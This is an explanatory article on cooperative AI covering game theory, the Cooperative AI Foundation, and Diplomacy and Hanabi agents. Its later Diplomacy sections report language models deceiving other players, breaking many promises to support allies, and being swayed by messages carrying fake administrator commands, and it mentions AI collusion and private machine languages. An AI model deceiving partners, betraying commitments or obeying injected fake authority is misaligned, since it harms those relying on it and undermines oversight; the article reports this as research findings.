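# Cooperative intelligence in AI: cooperation among AI systems, between AI and people, and among people with AI's help

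## What is cooperative intelligence, and who cooperates with whom?

Cooperative intelligence is the ability to achieve joint gains with many kinds of partners in many kinds of situations. Cooperation here means joint action that leaves the parties better off than they could otherwise have been, so it includes bargains between rivals as well as teamwork among friends. The study of cooperative intelligence in artificial intelligence (AI) is called cooperative AI. It covers AI systems that cooperate with one another, AI systems that cooperate with people, and software that helps people cooperate with each other. Computer scientists have worked on parts of this since the 1970s, mostly as multi-agent systems research, but the name and the attempt to treat it all as one subject date from about 2020.

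### A merge in traffic

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey that set out an agenda for the field, describes a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second driver would make room for it only if it keeps moving across and does not stay in his lane. Suppose Ana sits in the first car, which drives itself, and Ben drives the second by hand.

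An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals: a person, an AI system or an organisation. Ben is an agent who acts for himself. The software in Ana's car is an agent that acts for Ana, which makes her its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is by one agent's own goals, and for the car those goals are Ana's. Some invented payoffs will do:

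| What happens | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben keeps the gap closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben opens the gap and Ana's car moves on across his lane | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben opens the gap and Ana's car settles in front of him | 4 | −1 | 3 |

Ben gains a little when the car moves on, because a vehicle waiting to merge slows the lanes on both sides. If the car merges in front of Ben, it no longer has to look for another gap, but Ben is stuck behind it.

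Going from a closed gap to a clean crossing is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If the car instead settles in Ben's lane, the change is not a Pareto improvement because Ben is worse off, but the sum of the payoffs still rises from 0 to 3. That sum is one measure of social welfare, or how well a whole group does. The two criteria usually agree, but they don't here, and definitions of cooperative intelligence differ over which one to build on.

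The clean crossing is also hard to reach. Once Ben has opened the gap, Ana's car does better for her by settling (4 rather than 3). Ben can foresee this, so he keeps the gap closed. Neither side can then gain by changing only its own strategy, because Ben would drop to −1 if he opened the gap, and the car's choice makes no difference while the gap is closed. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium. Both sides get 0, although a clean crossing would have given Ana 3 and Ben 1. The situation is mixed-motive because their interests partly agree and partly conflict.

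One common way for the car to learn a strategy is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, describes the simplest case, in which the partner behaves in a fixed way, the learner plays a hundred or a thousand rounds with different policies, and the trainer keeps the policy that earned the most reward. Copies of the system are easy to make, so they can serve as practice partners. Training a system against or alongside copies of itself is called self-play.

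A self-driving car trained through self-play, only with copies of itself, may learn the habits of those copies. Dafoe and colleagues noted in 2020 that self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles had trouble with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction. They did not blame self-play in particular, and we can't infer from a 2020 observation how today's cars perform. But skill with one kind of partner does not necessarily carry over to another, which is why the definition above calls for many kinds.

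### The three pairings

Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield and colleagues (2021) gave a short statement of the programme in *Cooperative AI: Machines Must Learn to Find Common Ground*, published in *Nature* in May 2021. Four of the six authors had also worked on the 2020 survey. They asked scientists to reconceive AI as "deeply social". Self-driving vehicles, they wrote, were gaining mastery of the natural world but were still novices at coordinating with other cars and with pedestrians. They objected that AI research had long pictured a solitary machine in a world without other minds. A program that sorts photographs or steers a robot arm towards a cup does face such a world, because photographs and cups do not make plans or adapt to what the program does.

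Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who summarised the commentary in his *Alignment Newsletter*, lists its three clusters of research. In AI-AI cooperation, two or more systems work together, as in Hanabi, a card game whose players win or lose together, or Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. In AI-human cooperation, a system must understand a person and work with her. The central example is the assistance game, a mathematical model of a machine that serves a person's goals without knowing in advance exactly what they are. When several people are involved, the machine must also understand their norms and institutions. In human-human cooperation, AI helps people work with each other, as machine translation does for people who share no language.

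The pairings matter because the partners differ in what they can do. Machines can exchange far more information with one another than people can and react faster to each other's strategies, but Dafoe and colleagues warn that they may also develop a private language that people find hard to interpret. A machine working with a person has to account for human habits of thought, culture, and whether the person can predict its next action from its movements. When people cooperate with one another, an artificial agent among them can change how the group behaves, according to early studies that the survey cites.

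Shah doubts that the division is as deep as it looks. He argues that AI-AI and AI-human cooperation are almost special cases of human-human cooperation, in which the AI helps by being one of the parties, presumably on behalf of a person who would have done the job less well. On this view, the merge is really cooperation between Ana and Ben. That seems right about where the goals come from, but it is less useful for building the car, because translating Ben's words and predicting his next move are different engineering problems that can fail in different ways.

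Shah is also unsure about the research method. The commentary favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning for the AI-AI cluster, but Shah thought it might work better to train a large language model on text and then tune it to be cooperative using human judgements. Developers have since built chat assistants in a way much closer to Shah's suggestion. The foundation's course mentions the written principles that Anthropic introduced in 2022 to guide the fine-tuning of its Claude models. Those principles called for harmless and ethical replies from a chatbot talking to one user. In a course exercise, students draft principles that would encourage cooperation among agents.

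This bears on the commentary's boldest claim. According to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's summary, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), the authors doubt that work on other kinds of AI will produce cooperative intelligence as a side effect. That was a forecast that only tests of current systems can settle.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a shift from one model serving one user to settings with many systems, agents and people, and from mostly cooperative exchanges to mixed-motive ones. In 2026 the foundation observed that recent safety incidents had been "notably multi-agent", citing, as one example, the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

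The *Nature* commentary announced the foundation on 4 May 2021. The foundation's early web page lists an initial $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit; its current site names the backer as Macroscopic Ventures. An archived copy of the site lists the prospective board members as Allan Dafoe, Eric Horvitz and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the commentary, along with Ruairi Donnelly and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei left the board in March 2025. The foundation registered as a charity in Britain on 12 December 2022, according to the Charity Commission's register. It is still small. According to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, it spent about £1.7 million that year and funded three of the little over 350 applications to its new grant process.

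### Four elements

Cooperative intelligence has four elements in this literature: understanding, communication, commitment, and norms and institutions. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate all four with driving examples, and the merge between Ana and Ben shows why one element alone is rarely enough.

Understanding means working out what other agents want, believe and can do, and using that to predict their behaviour. A self-driving car benefits from knowing whether a pedestrian looking at her phone has noticed it, and from recognising that a driver cutting across fast traffic is in a hurry. It also needs to know local conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. In the merge, Ben's best choice depends on what he expects the car to do. If he puts the chance that it will move on at *p*, opening the gap gives him *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is better than the 0 he gets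 from keeping it closed when *p* exceeds one half.

So Ana's car has a reason to raise *p* by telling Ben what it is about to do. Communication on the road also includes reading a police officer's wave, letting others know that one is waiting in a narrow car park for a space that is about to come free, and warning the vehicles behind of debris. Two brands of self-driving car might need to exchange enough detail to travel safely in close convoy. Such communication works well when everyone wants the same thing. Ana's car could signal that it will keep moving, but Ben has no particular reason to believe it, because a car that meant to stay in his lane would send the same signal.

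Commitment is a credible way of binding one's own future action. If the car could bind itself to move on, the table would no longer include the outcome in which it settles. Ben would then have a choice between 0 and 1, and he would open the gap. Giving up an option would leave Ana better off. The survey also describes a driver in a car park who blocks the cars behind him while waiting for a space. He would gladly let them pass if he could be sure that none of them would take the space, but a flash of the headlights won't assure him of that. The survey discusses several ways to make such promises hold, including reputation, contracts, delegation to a third party and special hardware.

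Norms and institutions are the shared beliefs and rules that support the other elements. They may be informal, like a custom of taking turns where two lanes join, or formal, like a traffic code. Suppose a rule reduces Ana's payoff by 2 whenever her car settles in a lane after a driver has let it through. Settling now brings her 2 and moving on still brings 3, so the car moves on, and Ben, who knows the rule, opens the gap without anyone having to promise anything. On a larger scale, Dafoe and colleagues ask what congestion charge would do most for human welfare, and whether a navigation app could steer a population of drivers to a pattern of routes that is a Pareto improvement on the usual one. The drivers would also need an incentive to keep following the app.

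None of these skills is inherently cooperative. A car that predicts Ben well can also exploit him, and the Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an agent able to commit to an agreement could also commit to a threat. The foundation therefore prefers to fund work that advances cooperation more than it advances deception or coercion. This preference is hard to apply because the skills needed for each overlap so much.

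### Three definitions

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of the ability that these elements make up. Cecilia Tilli, who works at the foundation, collected six descriptions of cooperative AI while preparing for her job interview there and still found the concept unclear. In an online forum post, *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner*, Tilli (2024) attributes this to the field being young. Ana's car would be judged differently under each of three definitions of "cooperative intelligence".

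The *Nature* commentary refers to promoting "mutually beneficial joint action", even where the parties' incentives do not fully align. It is the only one of the three that makes the conflict of interest explicit, and it requires that every party gain. By this standard, a car that settles in front of Ben has not cooperated, even if it increased the sum of payoffs. But the standard ignores people outside the arrangement, so two firms that agree to raise their prices together would also meet it.

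The Cooperative AI Foundation describes cooperative intelligence as "the skills required for promoting cooperation between humans, machines, or organisations", and adds that defining those skills needs further research. This wording explicitly includes organisations. It also doesn't require the agent with the skills to be a party to the cooperation, so a translation program or a mediator counts. Nor does it require anything about results or motives. A car that understands Ben perfectly, persuades him that it will move on and then settles in his lane may have every skill on the list. In her later essay for the foundation on agent properties, Tilli separates capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do, and the foundation's wording covers only capabilities. The foundation's legal objects are narrower. The trustees' report explains the term as methods for achieving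 or enhancing cooperation "with other AI systems and/or with people", which on a literal reading leaves little room for tools that only help people deal with each other.

The existing definition that Tilli found most useful describes cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve their goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across a wide range of environments and other agents. Its new elements are this breadth and the agent's own goals. Without the breadth, a system that cooperates only with its own copies would qualify. The agent's own goals matter for practical reasons. The foundation's course includes a question about whether students would choose an assistant that always puts the common good first or one that looks after their interests. The expected answer is that most people and most companies would choose the second, so a definition that left out self-interest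 would describe a product with few buyers.

Its weak spot is the phrase "social welfare". If social welfare is the sum of payoffs, the car that settles in Ben's lane achieves its goal and promotes social welfare compared with a closed gap, even though Ben is worse off than if he had never made room. Compared with a clean crossing, it falls short, with a total of 3 instead of 4. Whether the car promotes social welfare therefore depends on the comparison as well as on the measure. The definition handles the price-fixing firms better, because their customers' losses count in the total. In a September 2025 comment under the post, Tilli wrote that she would now stress settings in which the parties are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed, which brings her closer to the position in *Nature*.

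Combining the commentary's emphasis on mutual gain with Tilli's emphasis on breadth defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve joint gains with many kinds of partners in many kinds of situations. This definition leaves open whether an agent will use the ability and whether doing so harms outsiders, which are better treated as separate questions. Researchers are still working on a formal definition precise enough to measure a system against.

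### Whose goals the AI must handle

Whose gains count as "joint gains" changes from one pairing to the next. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish an individual perspective, which focuses on one agent trying to do well among others, from a planner perspective, which focuses on the welfare of a whole population. The designer of Ana's car mostly takes the individual perspective, while the designer of a congestion charge mostly takes the planner perspective. Each designer also needs the other perspective, because a charge that ignores what drivers want will fail, and a car that can model the whole junction's problem can propose a better solution.

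The difficulties also differ among the three kinds of cooperation. For cooperation among AI systems, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures by the agents' incentives into miscoordination, conflict, and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with a common aim get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different aims fail to reach a bargain. In collusion, agents cooperate at the expense of others whose interests should count. When an AI cooperates with a person, an earlier difficulty is finding out what the person wants. An AI tool for a group can ask its members what they want, but must then decide how to handle conflicting answers.

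| Pairing | Whose goals count | How the AI comes to know them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with AI | Those of each system's principal | Its own principal's through training and instructions; the other side's through signals and past behaviour | Miscoordination, conflict or collusion (Hammond and colleagues) |
| AI with a person | The person's and, through social norms, those of other people whom the AI's actions affect | From what the person does, says and corrects | People's wishes are hard to infer, and people do not behave like the system's copies |
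| Person with person, helped by AI | Those of everyone in the group | Members state them, or the designers choose a measure of the group's welfare | Members disagree, and the choice of measure settles whose loss is acceptable |

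## How does mixed-motive cooperation differ from a zero-sum game?

The merge between Ana and Ben lies in the middle of a spectrum. At one end is pure common interest, where any change that is better for one agent is better for all, as when two people carry a sofa down a staircase. At the other end is pure conflict, where one agent's gain always comes with another's loss. The standard example is a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, where the two payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so no outcome can be better than another for both players. Everything in between is mixed-motive. Dafoe and colleagues point out that agents can cooperate anywhere on this spectrum except in pure conflict.

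Most of the famous successes of game-playing AI are in games of pure conflict. They depend on mathematical properties of two-player zero-sum games that mixed-motive games generally lack, so a method that produces a champion poker player may produce an agent that cooperates poorly.

### Why two-player zero-sum games are tractable

In the game of matching pennies, Ana and Ben each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, Ana wins 1 from Ben, and if they differ, Ben wins 1 from Ana. Suppose Ana shows heads with probability *q*. Her average payoff is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 if Ben shows heads, and 1 − 2*q* if he shows tails. One of these is negative unless *q* = ½, so her safest choice is *q* = ½. This guarantees her an average of 0 whatever Ben does, and Ben can hold her to 0 by also showing heads half the time.

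John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest average payoff that one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can hold her. This result is the minimax theorem, and that payoff is called the value of the game. A pair of strategies that secures the value for both sides is a Nash equilibrium. A computer can find one by linear programming, a standard method that stays practical as the table of payoffs grows.

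The players in a two-player zero-sum game also don't need to agree on an equilibrium, or even know that there is more than one. Suppose the game has two equilibria, and Ana plays her strategy from one while Ben plays his from the other. Her strategy guarantees her at least the game's value, and his prevents her from getting more. She therefore gets exactly that value, and neither of them can do better by switching strategies.

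These properties make zero-sum games very well suited to self-play. Once training reaches an equilibrium, no opponent can beat the system on average in a balanced game, even if the system knows nothing about them. This guarantee is modest. If Ben always shows heads, Ana could win every round, but her even mix still earns only 0 on average. In chess or poker, though, people make enough mistakes for a very safe player to beat them.

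### Three games without those guarantees

Dafoe and colleagues use three small games to show what goes wrong when interests are mixed. In each cell below, Ana's payoff comes first.

| Game | Both make the first move | Ana makes the first, Ben the second | Ana makes the second, Ben the first | Both make the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken (swerve, or drive straight) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
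| Stag Hunt (hunt stag, or hunt hare) | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate, or defect) | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, two drivers, Ana and Ben, race towards each other. In one equilibrium Ana drives straight and Ben swerves, and in another they do the reverse. Each prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, but if both play their part in the one they prefer, they both drive straight and crash. In a third equilibrium, each swerves half the time, and they average 0.75 each and crash in one run out of four. Ana's payoff is therefore 1.5, 0.5 or 0.75 depending on the equilibrium, so the game has no single value. She can still guarantee herself at least 0.5 by swerving. But if both play safe, each would have done better to drive straight while the other swerved, so safe play is no longer an equilibrium.

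In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first, but hunting stag is risky. Ana gets 1 if she and Ben both hunt stag, −1.2 if she hunts stag alone, and 0 if she hunts hare. If Ben hunts stag with probability *p*, her average payoff from hunting stag is *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*) = 2.2*p* − 1.2, which is above 0 only when *p* is above 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. If she thinks Ben is equally likely to hunt either, she should hunt hare. A minimax player would also choose hare, because it guarantees 0 and stag might bring −1.2, so two cautious players will keep hunting hare even though both would do better hunting stag.

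The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the players can't fail by aiming for different ones. Defecting gives Ana 1.5 instead of 1 if Ben cooperates, and 0 instead of −0.5 if he defects. She gains 0.5 by defecting either way, and so does Ben, so both defect and get 0. That is the most either can guarantee alone, but both would get 1 if they cooperated. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than the one where each secures the value of the game.

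### A shared part and a rival part

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai showed in 2013 how to split any two-player game into a game of pure common interest and a zero-sum game. They called this the coco decomposition, short for cooperative–competitive. In the common-interest game, both players receive half the sum of their original payoffs. In the zero-sum game, one player gains half the difference between those payoffs and the other loses the same amount. Adding each player's payoffs from the two games gives back that player's original payoff.

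If Ana and Ben both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shared part is 1 and the rival part is 0. If Ana then defects, the shared part drops to (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, while her rival part rises to (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. She loses 0.5 in the common game and gains 1 in the contest, so defecting wins by 0.5. The same sum for the other cases shows what Ana gains or loses by switching from the first move to the second:

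| Ana's switch | Ben's move | Shared part | Rival part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate to defect | Cooperates | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Cooperate to defect | Defects | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Stag to hare | Hunts stag | −1.6 | +0.6 | −1 |
| Stag to hare | Hunts hare | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Swerve to straight | Swerves | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Swerve to straight | Drives straight | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

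The rival part of the payoffs rewards the switch in every row. An agent that tried only to beat its partner by the widest margin would always defect, hunt hare and drive straight. Whether those choices also raise its own payoff depends on the shared part, which zero-sum training leaves out.

The Kalais also proposed a fair result for players who can sign binding agreements and pay each other. Each player receives the best payoff in the shared part plus their own minimax value in the rival part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that gives 1 + 0 = 1 each. In less symmetrical games, a player with the stronger position in the rival part receives a larger share. The proposal doesn't extend easily beyond two players.

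### When talk helps

In a zero-sum game, Ben has no reason to believe anything Ana tells him, because whatever she wants him to do is bad for him. In a mixed-motive game, talk may help even if it is cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoffs and don't bind anyone.

Announcing a plan works in the Stag Hunt. Suppose Ana says "stag". If Ben believes her, his best reply is to hunt stag, which makes stag her best choice too. She also has nothing to gain from lying, because a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other does. But if a hare hunter did better when the other hunted stag, Ana would want to say "stag" whichever she planned to hunt, and Ben would have less reason to trust her.

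In Chicken, Ana can announce that she will drive straight, and if Ben believes her, he should swerve. But Ben wants to make the same announcement, and he also gains from seeming not to have understood hers. Dafoe and colleagues note that a driver may feign deafness, disbelief or confusion. The two can therefore talk at length and still crash. Commitment works better than talk. If Ana visibly locks her steering wheel, Ben's best reply is to swerve, but if both lock their wheels at the same moment, their commitments cause a crash.

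Cooperation is harder still in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Ana would gain by breaking a mere promise to cooperate, whatever Ben does. Binding herself to cooperate unconditionally does not help either, because Ben can then defect and get 1.5. She needs to bind herself to cooperate if and only if Ben does, so that he gets 1 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects. Repeated play and binding agreements can create such conditions.

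### How much research went into pure conflict

Pure conflict makes up a small share of possible games. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with a taxonomy of the simplest ones, in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. There are 144 such games. In pure conflict, one player's ranking must be the exact reverse of the other's. Only one of the 24 possible rankings meets that condition, so 6 of the 144 games, or about 4%, are pure conflict. It is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by joining forces against the third.

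This count gives every ranking equal weight, but in real life some rankings are more common than others. For example, firms bid for the same contract more often than chance would suggest. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is also relatively rare in the real world, but that can't be established from the count alone.

They also checked which kinds of multi-agent problem each field focused on. Using keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional", they sorted papers into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest, then looked at which ones each field cited. Work on conflicting interests drew around 10–15% of the outgoing multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. Keywords classify papers only roughly, as the survey acknowledges, and even 15% is far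 from a majority. But the difference between the fields is large, and it fits the celebrated results up to 2020, which included backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft.

Researchers had good reason to start with zero-sum games, because theory told them what a perfect strategy would guarantee, so they could tell whether a method worked. Some of the methods also proved useful elsewhere. In counterfactual regret minimisation, which poker researchers developed, a program plays repeatedly and shifts towards the moves that would have given it better results. Other researchers later used it to improve play in mixed-motive games. But agents couldn't practise building trust or keeping agreements in zero-sum games, because neither is useful to them there.

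### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy lets researchers compare mixed-motive and zero-sum games under almost the same rules. Seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers, and a player who controls 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, but their promises are not binding, and they all reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another unit's attack, even a different player's, and much of the negotiation is about this support.

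If Diplomacy players agree to a draw, a common scoring rule squares each player's number of centres and divides it by the sum of all the squares. The scores always add up to 100%, so the game is formally zero-sum, but some players can still gain by cooperating. Three remaining powers with 12, 12 and 10 centres would score about 37%, 37% and 26%. If the first two cooperate to take three centres each from the third, the scores become about 48%, 48% and 3%. Between any two players, then, Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game, and the minimax theorem doesn't cover it. For this reason, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) warned in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that learning methods could not rely on the simplifying properties of two-player zero-sum games.

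Most early work on Diplomacy used the "no-press" version, which bans messages, so players can signal only through their moves. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a neural network to imitate the moves in more than 150,000 human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained their agent, DORA, entirely through self-play, without any human games.

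The researchers began with a two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the map and the enormous choice of moves but removes the alliances. Top players from an online Diplomacy site could practise against the team's program, DORA, as much as they liked before playing it in 26 official games. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. After a statistical correction for luck, its overall average was 78%. Although DORA was clearly better than these players, it was still some way from an equilibrium strategy. The team trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of DORA, and this new program won 90.5% of their games. A perfect equilibrium strategy would have held it to about half.

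The same method gave very different results with seven players. In these tests, one agent played against six copies of another, so an equal share of the score was one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games and plans a step ahead.

| The single agent | The other six players | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
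| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

An agent alone among DORAs did terribly, and DORA alone among agents with human habits did worse than average. Weak play by DORA can't explain both results. The clearest case is that of two agents trained separately with the same method, each of which did badly in a group of copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that self-play had led to incompatible equilibria. Support in Diplomacy works only if one player's order exactly matches the other's. Two allies may do equally well attacking from the north or from the south, but if each follows a different habit, the attack fails. This is a failure to coordinate, like the crash in Chicken. The evidence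 for incompatible equilibria is indirect, because nobody has proved that the method reaches an equilibrium with seven players.

### Keeping an agent close to human play

People are the partners that matter for most uses, and they have their own habits. Starting from human games helps, as the table shows, but further self-play can carry an agent away from them again. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore penalised an agent throughout its training for departing from human play. They first trained a model to imitate people. Their new agent, Diplodocus, then tried to maximise

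expected reward − λ × (distance from the human model),

where the distance measures how much the agent's probabilities for each move differ from a person's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B has an expected reward 0.1 higher. At the optimum, the agent multiplies each human probability by *e* raised to the power of reward/λ, then rescales the results to sum to one. With λ = 0.1, B's advantage multiplies its weight by *e*, or about 2.7, and the agent still plays A 77% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, and the agent almost always plays B.

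Diplodocus used a range of λ values to predict the other players' moves. This allowed for people of varying skill, including some who stick closely to human habits and some who calculate more. It then used a low λ to choose a strong reply.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested it in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one AI agent and six people, and nobody knew which player was the AI. Among the 43 players with at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%, slightly less than an equal share. The margins of error were wide, and the team did not claim to have beaten the best human players. They also asked three experts to assess the agents' games without telling them which agent was which. Each expert chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

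### Cicero and honest negotiation

Full Diplomacy lets players talk freely, and self-play helps even less there, because nothing pushes agents that invent their own way of communicating toward English. Meta's Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, combined a planner similar to Diplodocus with a small language model that had learned from about 40,000 human games with nearly 13 million messages. At each point, the planner predicted what every player would do and chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was addressing. The language model then wrote a message to fit those moves, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or tactically unwise.

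Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. It scored more than double the human players' average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

The design made Cicero fairly honest, at least about the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues had it write messages that matched its planned move, to maximise honesty and coordination, even though this could reveal an attack to its victim. Experts checked unfiltered messages from 126 situations and judged 93% of them consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model without access to the plan or the board. But Cicero recalculated its plan after every message and played the latest version, so it could promise support in good faith and then make a different move. Its messages about later turns were an even weaker guide to its moves, because it based them on a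 prediction of what a person would do and not on a plan of its own. A partner who has lost a province to a broken promise probably won't care that the promise was sincere when made. In the terms of the three games, Cicero's cheap talk was honest, but it had no way to commit itself.

It is also unclear how much Cicero's messages helped it win. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) organised about two dozen games between Cicero and people, including top players, and Cicero won nearly all of them. But people could reliably tell that it was a machine, and it was less deceptive and less persuasive than they were. In a separate test, copies of Cicero played 180 games with one another, and three of the seven players in each game could send messages. The best form of communication added an average of 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero,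 while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through tactics more than diplomacy. The games against people support this, but the games among copies are weaker evidence. Copies play alike, so they can often predict each other's moves without messages. A human ally who receives no messages has much less information for predicting moves.

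### Language models without special training

Cicero was built for one game, Diplomacy. More recently, *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model for the version without messages. The model scored 23.0% against a pool of earlier agents that included Cicero, with every agent's equilibrium search switched off. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. The test didn't cover negotiation or play with people.

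*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary chat models, with no extra training, in the full game of Diplomacy. The board was turned into text, and each tested model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a modest open model. The score combined years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi-K2 scored 40.6, and the weakest model, the small Gemma 3, scored 29.4. The models still made elementary errors, and the game engine rejected 6–14% of their orders. Devstral-Small won three games out of ten with the standard prompt and nine out of ten with one that pushed it to attack. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may well play better.

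Negotiation seems to have changed how o3, the strongest model, played. It beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. If so, a scoring rule that counts only conquests will underrate dependable allies.

In a less encouraging experiment, every other power began by regarding Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of messages to win them over. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had little effect. Lies worked 11% of the time, and messages containing a fake command from an administrator worked 31% of the time. All the targets were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, so other models may be harder to fool.

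The team also tracked whether four models kept their promises, over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The models kept promises to stay neutral most often, but broke most of their promises to support another player or join an attack. Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as strategic, because promises of support or joint attack restrict a player most. But the count also includes failures to act, and the models often got their support orders wrong even when they were trying to help, so while some broken promises are surely betrayals, others may be mistakes. Two AI judges did the scoring, and repeated judgements on a sample of messages agreed only moderately.

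## What do AI systems need in order to work together on one shared goal?

Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase can get it stuck even though they want the same thing. Suppose Ben goes first, walking backwards, and can't see the steps that Ana sees. At the landing they can turn the sofa left or right, and either works, but only if both choose the same way. Each person's best move therefore depends on what they expect the other to do.

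The Diplomacy agents that did badly among separately trained partners probably had this kind of trouble, but their interests also conflicted. Researchers can study coordination without that conflict in games where all the players share one score.

### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players work as a team to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card on a stack earns the team a point, so a perfect score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own.

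On each turn in Hanabi, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one other player's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding a card or completing a stack. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to identify all 25 cards it needs to play.

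So the players have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If Ana points out Ben's only red card early in the game, he doesn't learn its number, but he can guess that he can play it, because otherwise she probably wouldn't have used a token on it.

Experienced players use a more advanced move called the finesse. Suppose the white stack has reached 1, the red stack is empty, and a third player, Cleo, holds a red 2. Ana tells Cleo that this card is a 2. Cleo will assume it is the white 2 and play it, which would be a mistake. Ben, whose turn comes before Cleo's, foresees this mistake and wonders why Ana would cause it. Her hint makes sense only if Ben holds the red 1, most likely as his newest card. He plays that card without having seen it, and Cleo can then play her red 2. Ana uses one token to get two cards played, but she has to predict what Ben will believe about what Cleo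 will believe. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning theory of mind.

Hanabi also has bad equilibria. If nobody gives meaningful hints and nobody listens to them, no player can improve matters by changing alone.

Learning agents can become good at Hanabi with their training partners. The best one that Bard and colleagues reported averaged 23.9 points in the two-player game. They also tested ten independently trained versions of another agent, each of which scored at least 20 when playing with itself. When they paired different versions, the scores dropped sharply, and some versions got almost nothing with any new partner. The versions had learned incompatible codes. One used colour hints to say that the partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used them to say which card to play.

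Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the same problem with SAD, a leading agent of the time. They trained twelve versions, using three random starting points for each of four network designs. On average, a version scored 23.97 points with itself and 2.52 with the others. The drop was smaller for another self-play agent, which scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point. But agents from two companies would differ in much more than that.

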